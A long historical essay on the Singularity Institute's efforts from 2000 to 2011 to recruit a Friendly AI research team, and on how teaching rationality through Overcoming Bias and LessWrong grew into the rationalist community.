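# Building the rationalist community to recruit a Friendly AI research team

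## What the Singularity Institute wanted to build, and the people it lacked, 2000–2006

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was an American nonprofit that set out in 2000 to build a machine more intelligent than any human, with goals that would be good for humanity. The "Singularity" in its name meant the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. The institute needed a few exceptional researchers but could not find them. From 2006 its staff tried to recruit them indirectly by teaching a general audience how to reason, through the blog Overcoming Bias and later the website LessWrong, and by running public conferences and residential programmes. They hoped that some of the people who gathered would work on the problem of AI. The readers, meetups and organisations that grew out of this effort make up the rationalist community. The institute has been called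 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013.

Before the indirect route came several years of asking directly.

### The intelligence explosion, seed AI and Friendly AI

The institute's plans rested on an idea that Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder and for its first years its only researcher, traces in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* to a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good. If engineers build a machine that designs machines better than they do, it can design a better machine, which can design a better one again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Whether progress speeds up or levels off depends on how much each round of redesign yields. Suppose the first round makes a program 10% better at designing programs. If each later round yields half the gain of the one before, the program levels off at about 21% better than it began. If each gain is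 instead a fifth larger than the one before, the program is more than nine times as good after ten rounds and still speeding up. Nobody has settled which pattern real software would follow, but the institute planned for the second. Much of the survey *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) covers the limits that computation itself places on the process.

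A seed AI is a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human intervention. *Seed AI*, a reference entry on the LessWrong mirror GreaterWrong, gives this definition and credits Yudkowsky with the term. In *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a Published*, Yudkowsky described it more briefly to readers of the Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation concerned mainly with nanotechnology, as an AI that "can understand and rewrite its own source code". In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) described a seed AI that begins below human level, redesigns itself, and then does so again with the intelligence it has gained. He thought the best existing example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had found new ideas in game-playing and chip design.

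None of this determines what the finished machine will aim at. Friendly AI was the institute's name for a self-improving AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay good each time it rewrites itself. Yudkowsky published a book-length treatment, *Creating Friendly AI*, in June 2001. The institute's Wikipedia entry, which a blog reposted in November 2005 under the title *Yudkowsky* (2005), summarises one of the book's main points, that an AI has no complex tendencies except those its programmers put in. It would not be naturally arrogant or competitive, as people are, but it would have no natural empathy either, so someone has to give it good goals. In his 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky separated two parts of that job. One is to say what we want from the machine, which he called Friendliness. The other is to develop the theory of how to build a machine that does it.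 He compared the difference to "explaining toast, versus explaining a toaster oven". People argued about what the machine should do because that was easier to argue about, but the institute needed people to work out how to build it.

The argument for doing this early, with a small team, went roughly as follows. A seed AI's starting conditions matter more than anything its makers do later, because a program that has far outgrown them is hard to correct. Cheaper computing makes it easier to build a general AI without understanding it, but does not advance the theory of goals; the institute advertised one of its web pages as explaining why Moore's Law (the steady growth in computing power per dollar) worked against its research. A team that cared about the goal problem therefore had to solve it before a team that did not care reached general AI. Yudkowsky saw little hope in politics, reasoning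 that raising a hundred million dollars was hard but vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

The institute had not always been this cautious. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky wanted to move fast because he feared that nanotechnological weapons would destroy humanity first, and he aimed to finish a seed AI by 2010, preferably by 2005. By May 2004 the institute's approach had changed. Its first bulletin, Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice*, announced a policy of starting no project that carried a major existential risk until someone had proved that the net result would be good for all of humanity. Tyler Emerson, the executive director, wrote that the design for the AI itself was nearly complete but that much work remained on Friendliness. The design grew out of Yudkowsky (2002), *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which divides general intelligence into five layers: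 code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

A change in the planned size of the team did most to create a hiring problem. The *Plan* had called for an open-source project and a whole industry around it, modeled on Linux, because a mind was "simply too complex to be developed by any one project" with realistic funding. Such an industry can use thousands of ordinary programmers. After the founding, Yudkowsky added a note to the *Plan* withdrawing this proposal. He wrote that a better understanding of seed AI suggested it might take fewer resources than he had thought, and that a private research team would now design it in three stages.

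In July 2001 a member of a mailing list asked Yudkowsky why the institute did not put a project on SourceForge, a site for shared software, and let ten or twenty part-timers work on it. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: question for the singularity institute people*, wrote that the institute might open up the development of tools. In another message in the exchange, he wrote that a loosely attached volunteer might take on a cleanly separable part, but that the AI itself would need "continuous creativity and deep understanding from everyone on the team". The institute tried one open project, a programming language called Flare, which it launched that month and shelved within a year. After that, its plan depended on a few extraordinary people. Even recruiting them would not have been enough if Yudkowsky's first view of the problem was right.

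### Founding, money and the first audience

Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, met on the Extropians' mailing list, a forum for transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome human limits. They founded the institute in Atlanta on 22 July 2000. The reposted Wikipedia entry is the fullest account of the next five years, but it reads as if a supporter wrote it and is best checked against the institute's own papers where those exist.

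The institute was tiny. According to the entry, its funding doubled every year up to 2002, but this means little without the starting figure. Emerson's bulletin listed sums for March and April 2004: gifts of $7,000 and $1,200, two more of $200 each, and five monthly pledges totalling $280. It also opened an appeal for $10,000 in matching funds, all of it to pay Yudkowsky what Emerson called a subsistence salary. A fellowship appeal from July to October raised $35,000, according to the entry. Emerson, hired in March 2004, was only the institute's second full-time employee. Volunteers met in an internet chat room every Sunday evening.

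The institute's audience was correspondingly narrow. It operated mostly online, and its donors were mainly transhumanists and futurists who already thought that a badly made AI was a greater danger than biological or nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky and his colleagues wrote for the Extropians' list, for a list of self-described "Singularitarians", and for SL4, where Emerson posted the bulletin. They spoke at gatherings of the Foresight Institute and at a transhumanist conference at Yale. They occasionally reached a wider audience, but the institute attracted attention and well-known supporters more easily than researchers. In July 2004 it put up a website criticising Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, timed for the film *I, Robot*, and the popular technology site Slashdot linked to it. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil joined the advisory board that year. In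 February 2005 the institute moved to Silicon Valley, where dozens of its supporters lived.

Yudkowsky had seen early that he would need to recruit programmers, but he had not expected it to be hard. In June 1999, in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, Yudkowsky (1999) called seed AI his life goal and listed a programming community able to code it among the things he had to secure. When a correspondent pressed him in September 2000 about the scale of the undertaking, Yudkowsky (2000) answered in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?* that he would need great charisma only if he wanted brilliant hackers to work as janitors. He was offering "the most important job in the entire world", and he did not see why that should take much leadership. The *Plan* had been a little more careful. He wrote there that every true hacker wanted to code an AI and save the world, but he did not intend to rely on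 it.

### "So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer"

In the May 2004 bulletin, Emerson reported that the institute was close enough to building to begin forming its development team. The team had two confirmed members, one of them Yudkowsky, and finding more was a top priority. Emerson asked for "Singularitarians" with expertise in software engineering and cognitive science who might start immediately, part-time or full-time. Anyone interested was to read the team member requirements first, which were on SL4's wiki under the title "So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer".

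Yudkowsky had written the page, probably in 2003. *Yudkowsky and MIRI*, a 2017 blog post, gives that date and quotes the page at some length. The Wikipedia entry dates the release of a page with a nearly identical title to 1 June 2004, but Emerson was already sending applicants to the requirements two weeks earlier.

For most posts, the page listed programming skill as the main requirement, along with experience and "sustained reliable output". Some knowledge of the basics of cognitive science would help. Yudkowsky wanted the best "True Hackers" he could find, and expected that they would "probably, but not definitely" work in Java. Academic credentials counted for little. He was tempted to say that a doctorate in AI would be "negatively useful", though he would not hold one against a candidate. Candidates also needed what he called a sharp sense of Singularity ethics. One later reader took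 several pages of the text to mean that the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough, and was irritated that a remark about Java followed.

The page offered little to people below that level. A decent hacker could do some tasks that were separable from the deep problems, so there might be "a limited number of slots for nongeniuses", with very tight competition for each. Readers who did not expect to win one got the impression that they could give money instead.

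Yudkowsky wrote that much of the page was there "for the express purpose of scaring people away". The people the institute would hire did not need to read all of it, because they could fill in the rest from a hint. The page worked as a filter on the assumption that able people know they are able, so a forbidding notice would put off only the others.

Later testimony counts against the assumption. In December 2009 the institute invited applications for its visiting fellowships, a different and much broader scheme. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, Salamon (2009) wrote that more than one brilliant and capable person had held back from contacting the institute, unsure of being "good enough". "That kind of timidity destroys the world, by failing to save it," she added, and she asked doubters to write anyway and leave any refusal to the institute. In the discussion that followed, several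 readers named the recruitment page as one cause. One had taken from it that only the cool kids could play. Another said that the page had discouraged him, but that people had since told him he might be of some use and he had applied that day. Elsewhere a reader remembered a text that told anyone with an IQ below 9,000 to do nothing except donate, and recognised the page when somebody linked to it, though he conceded that it might never have mentioned IQ.

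Yudkowsky replied to readers of the 2009 call that the page described the final programming team, not every job at the institute, and that it certainly needed updating. He added that Anna Salamon, who wrote the call, could cooperate with a much wider range of people than he could. By then he no longer thought of AI as a coding problem. If he was right, the institute had used the page for years to recruit for the wrong skill. He mentioned the International Mathematical Olympiad as the kind of thing that would catch his attention in an application.

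The page also did the institute some harm among professionals. *Yudkowsky and MIRI* describes a 2017 conversation in which a machine-learning researcher brought up the page as plainly the work of a crank. Its author had himself at first taken the page for a parody. He asked Yudkowsky whether he would retract it, or whether he saw it as a scientist might see a paper from 2003, with conclusions that were not great and that he would not repeat now that science had moved on. Yudkowsky skimmed the page and said that it was more like the old paper.

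It is hard to judge how much the page affected recruitment. The complaints come from a few people, all of whom were still interested enough to read the institute's appeals years later, and the page was meant to put most readers off. Salamon's remark is better evidence, since she dealt with applicants and was speaking of capable ones, but she gave no number beyond "more than one". The institute also faced obstacles unrelated to the page. It was raising money for one subsistence salary, its policy forbade it to begin the project it was hiring for, and it was recruiting from a few mailing lists. A warmer notice might have brought in two or three more people, but it could hardly have filled a team.

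Plenty of people liked the idea. By September 2005 would-be seed AI programmers had their own mailing list, "seedaiwannabees". *Fwd: Introduction TRANSPLANTED from seedaiwannabees* (Corwin, 2005) copied part of its discussion to SL4, including a message in which Michael Wilson doubted the real value of a large implementation team. Wilson, a British software engineer, had been an associate researcher at the institute since June 2004 and was its only successful research hire. In November 2005 the institute's Wikipedia entry still listed only him and Yudkowsky as researchers. The *Plan* had anticipated one or two developers at the start and a couple of dozen people once a major sponsor appeared, and it had named 2005 as the preferred year for finishing a seed AI. At the end of that year the institute still had not decided between C++ and Java. Its direct appeals had produced almost nothing by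 the start of 2006, a failure that Yudkowsky later attributed to how his audience reasoned.

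## The argument for teaching rationality in order to find researchers

In a 2011 interview, the mathematician John Baez asked Yudkowsky to describe his goals, now that he seemed to be building a community of people who wanted to think better. Yudkowsky replied that his long-term goal had not changed. He wanted life descended from humanity to survive and keep its values, and he still thought self-improving AI was the best means. But after a few years of "beating my head against the wall trying to get other ...", he had concluded that he had to go back and explain the basics people needed to follow the advanced arguments.

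He had told a similar story in 2009, soon after LessWrong opened, in a post called *Rationality*. He wrote that many causes, such as atheism and the legalisation of marijuana, need listeners who are a little more rational than usual, and that the Singularity Institute was an extreme case. After years of "bogging down", he had turned in frustration to the job of creating rationalists.

The rest of the argument comes from replies that Yudkowsky wrote in December 2009, in the discussion under Salamon's call for visiting fellows. Pieced together, it runs as follows:

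1. The skills that Friendly AI research needs do not exist in any profession.
2. A job advertisement therefore cannot select for them.
3. People cannot follow the case for working on AI until they know certain ideas about judgement and choice, such as scope insensitivity and expected utility.
4. A large audience that has learned these ideas will contain a few people who can do the research.
5. Many of the others will give money or help in some other way.

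Yudkowsky had been blogging since 2006 when he wrote this argument, so he was justifying a strategy already under way. He may have arrived at it through less orderly reasoning than he presents.

### Work that no profession trains people for

The December exchange began when a reader asked why the institute would choose "a predominantly amateur talent pool" like LessWrong. If it mattered so much to build Friendly AI first, he wrote, the institute should gather people from Google, Intel, IBM and DARPA, the American military's research agency.

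Yudkowsky answered that those places were "not nearly high-end enough". He wanted a very small team with as many kinds of genius as possible, drawn from winners of the international mathematics and programming olympiads, other brilliant young people, and experienced older stars. The professional skills he needed did not exist, so he looked for proof that people were talented and learned quickly. The same reader pointed out that Ben Goertzel, who ran a company working on general AI, already had a design and some working code. Yudkowsky replied that code was easy and that the first step was to know which code to write. He already knew that he could not yet write a Friendly AI, and he saw no use in programming for five years to find that out.

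Yudkowsky described the first step in more detail in his conversation with Baez. Gandhi does not want people to die, so he would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people. Similarly, an AI that can rewrite itself should refuse any rewrite that changes its goals. Yudkowsky could not turn this informal argument into a proof. An AI that checks each rewrite by proving it safe has to trust its own proofs, and Löb's theorem limits how far it can do so. The theorem implies that if a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it can also prove P. A system that could prove this statement for every P could therefore prove that 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless. So the AI cannot give a blanket guarantee of its own proofs, or of those of a successor that reasons by the same rules. Yudkowsky was looking for a decision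 theory that avoided this problem.

Experience at Intel would not prepare anyone for that problem, so his first premise holds up well in this respect. The professionals closest to it were logicians and decision theorists in universities, and Yudkowsky had a low opinion of how universities choose their problems. He told Baez that Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, used to ask colleagues what the important problems in their field were, and then why they weren't working on them. Yudkowsky's explanation was that an important problem doesn't offer an 80% chance of another publication within three months. Baez agreed in part, but said that tenure gives people great freedom to take risks and that plenty of them use it.

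Yudkowsky's own description of the work, though, makes Olympiad winners an odd choice for it. He guessed that 95% of the difficulty lay in finding out which theorem was true and worth proving, and only the rest in the proof, which is the part contests reward. His summer colleague Marcello, a Stanford student who had trained for mathematics competitions, once proved in thirty seconds a result that Yudkowsky had failed to prove in an hour. Yudkowsky's contribution was to object to some of Marcello's final results, and perhaps half of the results he objected to were wrong. He evidently valued both abilities, but a medal is evidence only of skill at proof.

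A doctoral student raised the same difficulty in the 2009 thread. He had come across many superstars at the computing olympiad. During his doctorate he had since learned that skill at small problems did not necessarily carry over to AI research, where one has to put together a body of work, see analogies between theories and predict which direction will be fruitful. Yudkowsky could reply that he had asked for proof of learning speed, which a medal does show. But a medal is a weak guide to taste in problems, which he said the work mostly required.

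Another reader thought it arbitrary to set a level of ability below which nobody could make progress. He argued that Friendly AI still had plenty of easy progress to make, because nobody had seriously considered the problem in those terms. If good but unexceptional researchers could do useful work, the institute could have hired a few of them in the usual way and would not have needed to search a large public for geniuses. In 2009 neither side had much evidence, since hardly anyone had tried to work on the problem.

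### What an advertisement cannot ask for

Yudkowsky wrote that most people who considered the problem did not realise how impossible it was to write a job advertisement for the skills he needed. He thought LessWrong was probably as close to one as he could get.

Taken literally, this does not follow from what he wanted. The institute could easily advertise for people with olympiad medals, but it would be harder to advertise for good judgement about confusing questions, because no certificate attests to it and many applicants would claim it. On LessWrong people argued about such questions in public, and the institute could watch how they did it.

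The thread itself contains an example. Yudkowsky had posted a sketch of his timeless decision theory on the site. Roughly, the theory tells an agent to choose as though it were settling the output of its own reasoning wherever that reasoning occurs, including in any copy of itself or any predictor that simulates it. He had also posted a list of related problems that he could not solve, and one of the readers who later argued with him about publishing had solved one of them. An employer would value such evidence of ability very highly. But it is a single case, and Yudkowsky had already framed the problem.

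The doctoral student pointed out that Google wanted much the same people and had far more resources. He had met "deeply brilliant superstars" there, and he did not mean well-trained coders. Some readers then asked whether Google would build a general AI before the institute did. One of them estimated the chances that Google would decide to try, that it could assemble a capable team, and that the team would succeed. He thought all three were fairly high, but said he had very low confidence in his estimates. The doctoral student thought Google was quite unlikely to try, because so few people saw general AI as a problem to tackle now. Even tenured professors, who could work on what they liked, rarely chose it.

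Yudkowsky conceded that the institute could hire people from these firms for management, publicity and other support, which was Salamon's side of the work, and that some of them might even join the final team of programmers. He insisted only that nobody could hire programmers for that team at random "from anywhere, not even Google". By this point the two sides agreed that very able people worked at Google, and that the institute lacked a way to make them care about its problem. A reader had already made a similar point in answer to the original question, saying that attracting talented people meant convincing them that Friendly AI was worth their time, which required strong arguments about its risks and benefits.

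### Whether people need a course before they can follow the case

Yudkowsky told Baez he thought the arguments alone would fail, because saving the world through AI research could not compete with a "Society for Treating Rare Diseases in Cute Kittens" unless the audience knew about scope insensitivity, the affect heuristic and marginal expected utility. Scope insensitivity is the tendency to feel much the same about a harm whether it hurts thousands or billions of people. The affect heuristic is the habit of substituting a good or bad feeling for a judgement. Expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, and marginal expected utility is the change in that sum from one more dollar or one more worker.

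Suppose $1,000 can either cure one sick kitten for certain or, given to AI research, lower the chance of a catastrophe that would kill seven billion people by one in a billion. The research would save seven human lives in expectation. A donor who goes by feeling will still choose the kitten, because he can picture it but can't picture seven billion people. A donor who has learned to multiply the probability by the number of lives will choose the research. Yudkowsky thought the problem of stable goals in a self-improving AI did exceptionally well on this kind of calculation. He looked for a problem with high impact, high variance, points of leverage and few other people working on it, and he claimed that this one had no realistic competitor on any three of the four.

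The calculation depends, though, on how much the gift lowers the chance of catastrophe, which nobody had measured. If the reduction is one in a trillion, the gift saves 0.007 of a life in expectation, and there is a case for giving to the kittens instead. A course in expected utility teaches people how to use this probability but does not tell them what it is. To estimate it, they need to judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely and whether the institute could affect it, and well-trained people can disagree about both.

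The training wasn't strictly necessary either, since the institute's early transhumanist donors had accepted the case years before Yudkowsky started teaching. The ideas more plausibly raise the share of newcomers who take the case seriously, and this is most plausible for people with no prior liking for futurism.

*Rationality* itself gives a reason to doubt that the audience needed expected utility. In it Yudkowsky recalled the incoming president of an unnamed organisation remarking that it had had little luck with the message that supporting it was the best thing anyone could do, while the X-Prize Foundation, which offers large cash prizes for feats of engineering, had done very well by telling rich people that here was a cool thing they could do. Yudkowsky agreed, writing that people are nothing like expected utility maximisers and that a claim to be the best adds little motivation while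 raising the burden of proof. But a supporter who will respond to a cool project can do so without the course. Only the few people whom the institute would ask for a career had to weigh the claim to be the best.

The teaching also carried a risk that Yudkowsky's own lessons describe. He told Baez that if he could convey only one idea, it would be the difference between rationality and rationalisation. In his example, one of two boxes holds a diamond. An honest inquirer lists the signs on both boxes, weighs them, and then writes at the bottom of the page that Box A has, say, a 37% chance of holding it. A salesman hired by the owner of Box A first writes at the bottom that Box A holds the diamond, then fills the page above with arguments. His arguments cannot make the conclusion any truer, because he chose it before looking at the signs.

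A recruiter who designs a course so that its graduates will see the merit of his own project is somewhat like a salesman. In Yudkowsky's favour, he drew the material from probability theory and psychology, and readers could turn it against him, as several did in that same thread. Less reassuringly, he wrote there that reading LessWrong from start to finish should be enough for an intelligent person to discard the existing projects to build general AI. He considered his work of explaining this pretty much done, and the rest public relations. If the course improved judgement in general, some of its best graduates should have ended up disagreeing with him about AI, for reasons he could respect. Near-unanimity on so uncertain a question would be a bad sign, though it might only mean that the doubters had stopped reading.

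### The search for a few people in a large audience

One reader spoke of attracting "one-in-a-million people". If the institute needed people that rare, 10,000 readers drawn at random from the public would include 0.01 of them on average. For the site to expect even one among 10,000 readers, such people had to be a hundred times more common in its audience than in the public. If only one in ten of them would change career, they had to be a thousand times more common for the institute to expect one recruit. This is conceivable, since long posts on probability and the philosophy of mind do attract unusual readers. But the institute would still have relied more on how strongly the posts selected for talent than on how many people read them.

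There were more direct ways to reach the same people. The doctoral student suggested that someone from the institute give a guest lecture at national olympiad training camps, where he thought the students "would easily pick up the whole problem from a half hour talk". Someone replying for the institute liked the idea, but the institute knew alumni only of the American mathematics and computing camps, and the student could offer contacts only in Australia. Another reader noted that Duke University sold the names of children who had scored very highly on the SAT, a college entrance test, in seventh grade. The doctoral student also proposed talks at Google, but expected them to be harder because Google had a somewhat insular culture and its staff heard so much hype that many might tune out anything that sounded futuristic.

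If he was right about the half-hour talk, there was much less reason for the strategy, because the people Yudkowsky most wanted would not have needed years of blog posts. But a student who understands the problem after a talk may still go back to his studies the next day rather than give up a career for it. The years of reading might have mattered most for building commitment. The institute could have tested this at little expense by giving the talks and counting how many students wrote to it afterwards. Salamon's fellowship was a way to test both the ability and the commitment of chosen readers by bringing them to live and work with the institute.

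### A popular book ahead of a technical paper

The reader who had started the exchange then asked where the mathematics was. Yudkowsky replied that his 2002 design for general intelligence was "out the window". He said he had worked over the summer on something related to timeless decision theory but could not be more specific. Writing up the mathematics he had already described, "with impressive Greek symbols so it can be published", was a lower priority than his book on rationality.

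Another reader asked him why, thinking that high-quality technical papers would do much more than a popular book to catch and hold the attention of exceptional people. Yudkowsky later told Baez that the book was for anyone not frightened of addition, multiplication and division, and that its long middle part was for people who did not want even that much math. He planned 27 chapters, totaling 135,000 to 270,000 words. A logician who might make progress on Löb's theorem needs a precise statement of the problem far more than a chapter on what evidence is.

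Yudkowsky answered piecemeal over the rest of the discussion. He did not have time to write both at once. When a critic reminded him that unpublished research does not count, he called this a status game. He was happy for others at the institute to publish, but he thought the people doing the research should deal with reality and ignore appearances. He also thought he lost little by talking only to academics who would discuss a blog post. He expected the demands never to end. Once he had invented something, people would ask for journal publication, then for prominent supporters, and then for the agreement of the whole field.

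His best answer was that the theory was unfinished. He had not formalised part of its central equation. The theory also needed causal networks (diagrams of what influences what) extended to cover uncertainty about logical facts, and he could describe that extension only intuitively. He thought that earlier theorists had covered a similar gap with symbols and so failed to notice the work that remained.

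This is a good reason not to pretend to rigour, but it does not explain why he could not write down plainly what he had and mark the gaps. The reader who had solved one of his problems pressed him on this. That reader wrote that he understood the theory well enough to take ideas from it, but not well enough to look for its flaws. A scientific publication should let readers look for flaws. Somebody who gets stuck trying to rebuild a theory from a list of ingredients cannot tell whether he or the theory is at fault, and he will give up unless he is highly motivated and has great trust in its inventor.

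This was a serious problem for recruitment. Readers who already trust the inventor stay with a theory in this state, but sceptical experts give up on it because they have no way to check it and no particular reason to persevere. Yudkowsky pointed out that Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the site, and some others had understood it from the posts, but they were already regular readers. Someone else compared Yudkowsky to an artist who had never shipped anything, and asked what he would leave behind if a bus hit him.

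A cryptographer in the discussion took a middle position. He had published a design only on a mailing list and his homepage, and it had still collected more than eighty citations, so a complete explanation could spread without a journal. But he needed no outside funding and could ignore status. The institute depended on donations, and most of its potential donors were not experts in AI or decision theory, so he asked what besides status they could judge it by. Yudkowsky called this fair enough and repeated that some things had a higher priority. He was probably wrong about the priorities, since a few plain pages on the open problems would have taken far less time than the book. The institute later turned to academic papers.

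### Money and help from everyone else

In *Rationality*, Yudkowsky wrote that not all the rationalists he created would be interested in his own project, and that this was fine because nobody can capture all the value they create. He proposed that causes that benefit from clearer thinking should share teaching material and each spread a little rationality alongside their own work. An atheist group would then gain from readers whom a drug-reform group had taught, and vice versa.

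Yudkowsky anticipated the obvious objection that a dollar given to one cause cannot go to another. He answered that people keep separate mental accounts and spread their gifts to reduce their regret if one cause fails, so a new cause may increase the total they are willing to give. He offered no figures, but one could test the claim by checking whether people who take up a second cause give less to the first.

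The arrangement required each cause to avoid claiming to be the most important one in nearly all public discussion, and to argue over priorities in a forum set aside for that. If a group took supporters from the common pool and never mentioned the other projects, the shared materials could leave that group out. This was awkward for the Singularity Institute, because people had to hear about AI before they could volunteer. If LessWrong had followed the rule strictly, its readers would have heard rather little about AI, but discussing AI more made the site less useful to everyone else.

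The 2009 discussion includes one person of the kind the plan needed, who had learned enough to want the work done and to see that he was not the one to do it. This reader, who sympathised with Yudkowsky, said he would find it easier to invent his own decision theory than to verify someone else's finished one. He said he would need several years of study in related fields before he could trust his own reasoning about it. He thought the practical course was to earn money and donate it specifically for getting someone to finish the theory.

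### Finding researchers, improving them and raising good sense

Yudkowsky used the word "rationality" for three aims, any of which could succeed while the others failed. He wanted to find people who could do the research, make people better at it, and raise what he called the "sanity waterline" for everyone.

A site can find researchers without teaching them anything, just as a newspaper puzzle can find code-breakers. The evidence in favour would be a list of people who did good work on the problem, came to it through the blogs, and would probably not have come otherwise. The evidence against would be that most of the good researchers arrived through university friends or worried about AI before they read Yudkowsky, or that a few lectures at olympiad camps had a higher yield. Yudkowsky told Baez that since he began to explain the basics the institute had been growing "at a better clip" and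 attracting more interesting people, but he gave no numbers. In the same years the institute had also started its public conferences, and Kurzweil had brought the Singularity to a wide readership with a book in 2005, so the blogs cannot account for all of the improvement.

There is a particular reason to expect lessons in rationality to improve researchers in this field. Yudkowsky told Baez that large parts of rationality follow from compact principles. Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a belief on new evidence, Solomonoff induction gives simpler hypotheses a higher initial probability, and the expected utility formula is the rule for choosing. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter had combined all three in a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, so a reader who learned what it means to believe and choose well was also learning the beginnings of AI theory. But people's errors are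 messier than the principles, and Yudkowsky thought they had to be corrected one at a time. He said he needed more mathematics for the next stage of his own research, and he planned to spend at least a year studying it. A fair test would take applicants of equal ability, teach rationality to a randomly chosen half, and compare the two groups' research some years later. If a mathematics course of the same length improved research more, the institute should have taught that instead.

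The wider aim is easier to measure because it does not depend on anybody doing research. Yudkowsky mentioned studies in which fewer than half of students finished their papers by the date they had been 99% sure of meeting. If a group of LessWrong readers did clearly better than that, and better than similar people who had never seen the site, that would be good evidence that the teaching worked. The readers' own opinion would be poor evidence, since people tend to think themselves less biased than average, as Baez noted. Baez was also distressed that people with different visions of the future did most of their serious thinking among the like-minded, where each group grew more confident than an outsider would find reasonable. If readers became more confident but no more accurate, that would count against the teaching, even if a dozen of them went on to work for the institute.

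## Overcoming Bias, the Sequences and the founding of LessWrong, 2006–2011

Yudkowsky first taught on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, started in November 2006. At about the same time, Hanson became a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Nick Bostrom directed. In a short autobiography, Hanson credits tenure, which he had received the year before, with letting him start a blog. He adds that his colleagues had liked it when senators denounced his plan for a prediction market, in which traders would bet on political events.

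### Two authors and a daily deadline

The first posts on Overcoming Bias went up on 20 November 2006, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias*. Three days later, another blog announced the launch in *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006). The post listed Hanson, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hal Finney and Peter McCluskey among the contributors and treated Overcoming Bias as part of the Future of Humanity Institute. The connection was looser, as none of the organisations that Overcoming Bias named as supporters paid anyone to write for it or necessarily endorsed its contents, according to its *About* page.

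The Oxford connection probably helped Yudkowsky all the same. After years on transhumanist mailing lists, he was now writing alongside a tenured professor. Two years later, one reader, the blogger nameandnature (2008), still called the site the Oxford institute's blog. The bias in the blog's title was cognitive bias, the systematic mistakes that people tend to make. nameandnature quoted the founders' hope that, once people knew the common patterns of error, "maybe we can work around them ourselves, or build social structures for smarter groups".

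A few dozen people wrote for the blog, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of it. Their subjects included psychology, microeconomics, probability, decision theory and "even a bit of Artificial Intelligence now and then".

On the *Overcoming Bias* page of his website, Yudkowsky writes that he posted daily from August 2007 to May 2009, by which time LessWrong had opened, and puts the traffic at about a quarter of a million page views a month. One post a day for those 22 months would come to about 670 posts. He had suspected that he would write faster if he had to publish every day, and he called the experiment "a smashing success". Each post built on earlier ones, and Yudkowsky later listed among his mistakes not organising them better or setting up a wiki much sooner.

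### How lessons on belief led to claims about AI

Yudkowsky grouped many of the posts into linked series, and readers called the whole body of work the Sequences. The posts depended on one another from the start, but their structure was closer to a web than a fixed order. Yudkowsky suggested reading them chronologically. Most later readers know the order Rob Bensinger gave them when he edited the posts into an e-book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, which MIRI published in 2015. Bensinger sorted 333 posts into 26 sequences, four of them almost entirely new groupings, so the neat progression is partly his.

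The e-book has six parts. *Map and Territory* covers evidence and beliefs that people profess without holding. *How to Actually Change Your Mind* covers rationalisation, politics and why it is hard to give up an opinion. *The Machine in the Ghost* discusses evolution, purposes and how words mislead. *Mere Reality* covers physics and the claim that minds are physical, and *Mere Goodness* covers values. The last part, *Becoming Stronger*, contains Yudkowsky's account of his own errors and describes the community he hoped to found.

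Several arguments in these parts lead towards AI. One starts from the lesson that mystery is a fact about the person who is puzzled, so the fact that consciousness feels mysterious to us does not mean its true explanation will be. *Rifts in Rationality*, the economist James D. Miller's review of the e-book, argues that if the brain has no supernatural ingredient, then matter can think, and engineers should be able to build a thinking machine. It adds that such a machine could well surpass the brain, which is a very inefficient computer and evolved under constraints that engineers do not face. A reader who accepts that minds are not special has already accepted the first premise of the case for Friendly AI.

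A second line of argument starts with natural selection, which shaped human wants to suit prehistoric conditions. Nothing guarantees that a mind with a different history will want the same things. In Miller's version of the argument, any superintelligence would arrive at our value of π, but there is no reason to expect it to arrive at our morality. Even a superintelligence that was indifferent to us might use the atoms in our bodies for something else. The posts then discuss what a good outcome would be. *Less Wrong/2009 Articles/Summaries*, written by the volunteers PeerInfinity, Unnamed and Wellthisisaninconvenience, gives the thesis of *Free to Optimize* as a preference for a world with better rules, which people can understand and use to shape their own future, over a world with a deity that answers prayers. The post is ostensibly about happiness, but it also implies that the makers of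 a very powerful AI should not build such a deity.

The third line concerns choice. *The Allais Paradox* and *Zut Allais!*, two posts from 2008, dealt with gambles in which people choose inconsistently, according to the one-line entries in Alignment Forum's *Less Wrong/2008 Articles/Summaries*. Offered $24,000 for certain or a 33 in 34 chance of $27,000, most people take the certain sum. Offered a 34% chance of $24,000 or a 33% chance of $27,000, most people take the second gamble. Yet the second pair is the first pair with a 34% chance of getting to play, since 34% of 33/34 is 33%. Anyone who values $24,000 at more than 33/34 of the value of $27,000 must therefore also prefer the 34% chance, as multiplying both sides by 0.34 shows. A person can avoid the inconsistency by saying that certainty is worth something in itself because it spares them regret. Otherwise, they should choose by expected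 utility, which was both the institute's model of how an advanced AI would choose and its way of comparing charities.

Miller's own review follows the same route. He explains scope insensitivity and says it most harms charities that try to save all of humanity. Just before describing the institute, he warns readers about the absurdity heuristic, the habit of dismissing whatever sounds absurd, though he grants that the habit is usually reasonable. He also discloses that he had given the institute money and spoken at one of its events.

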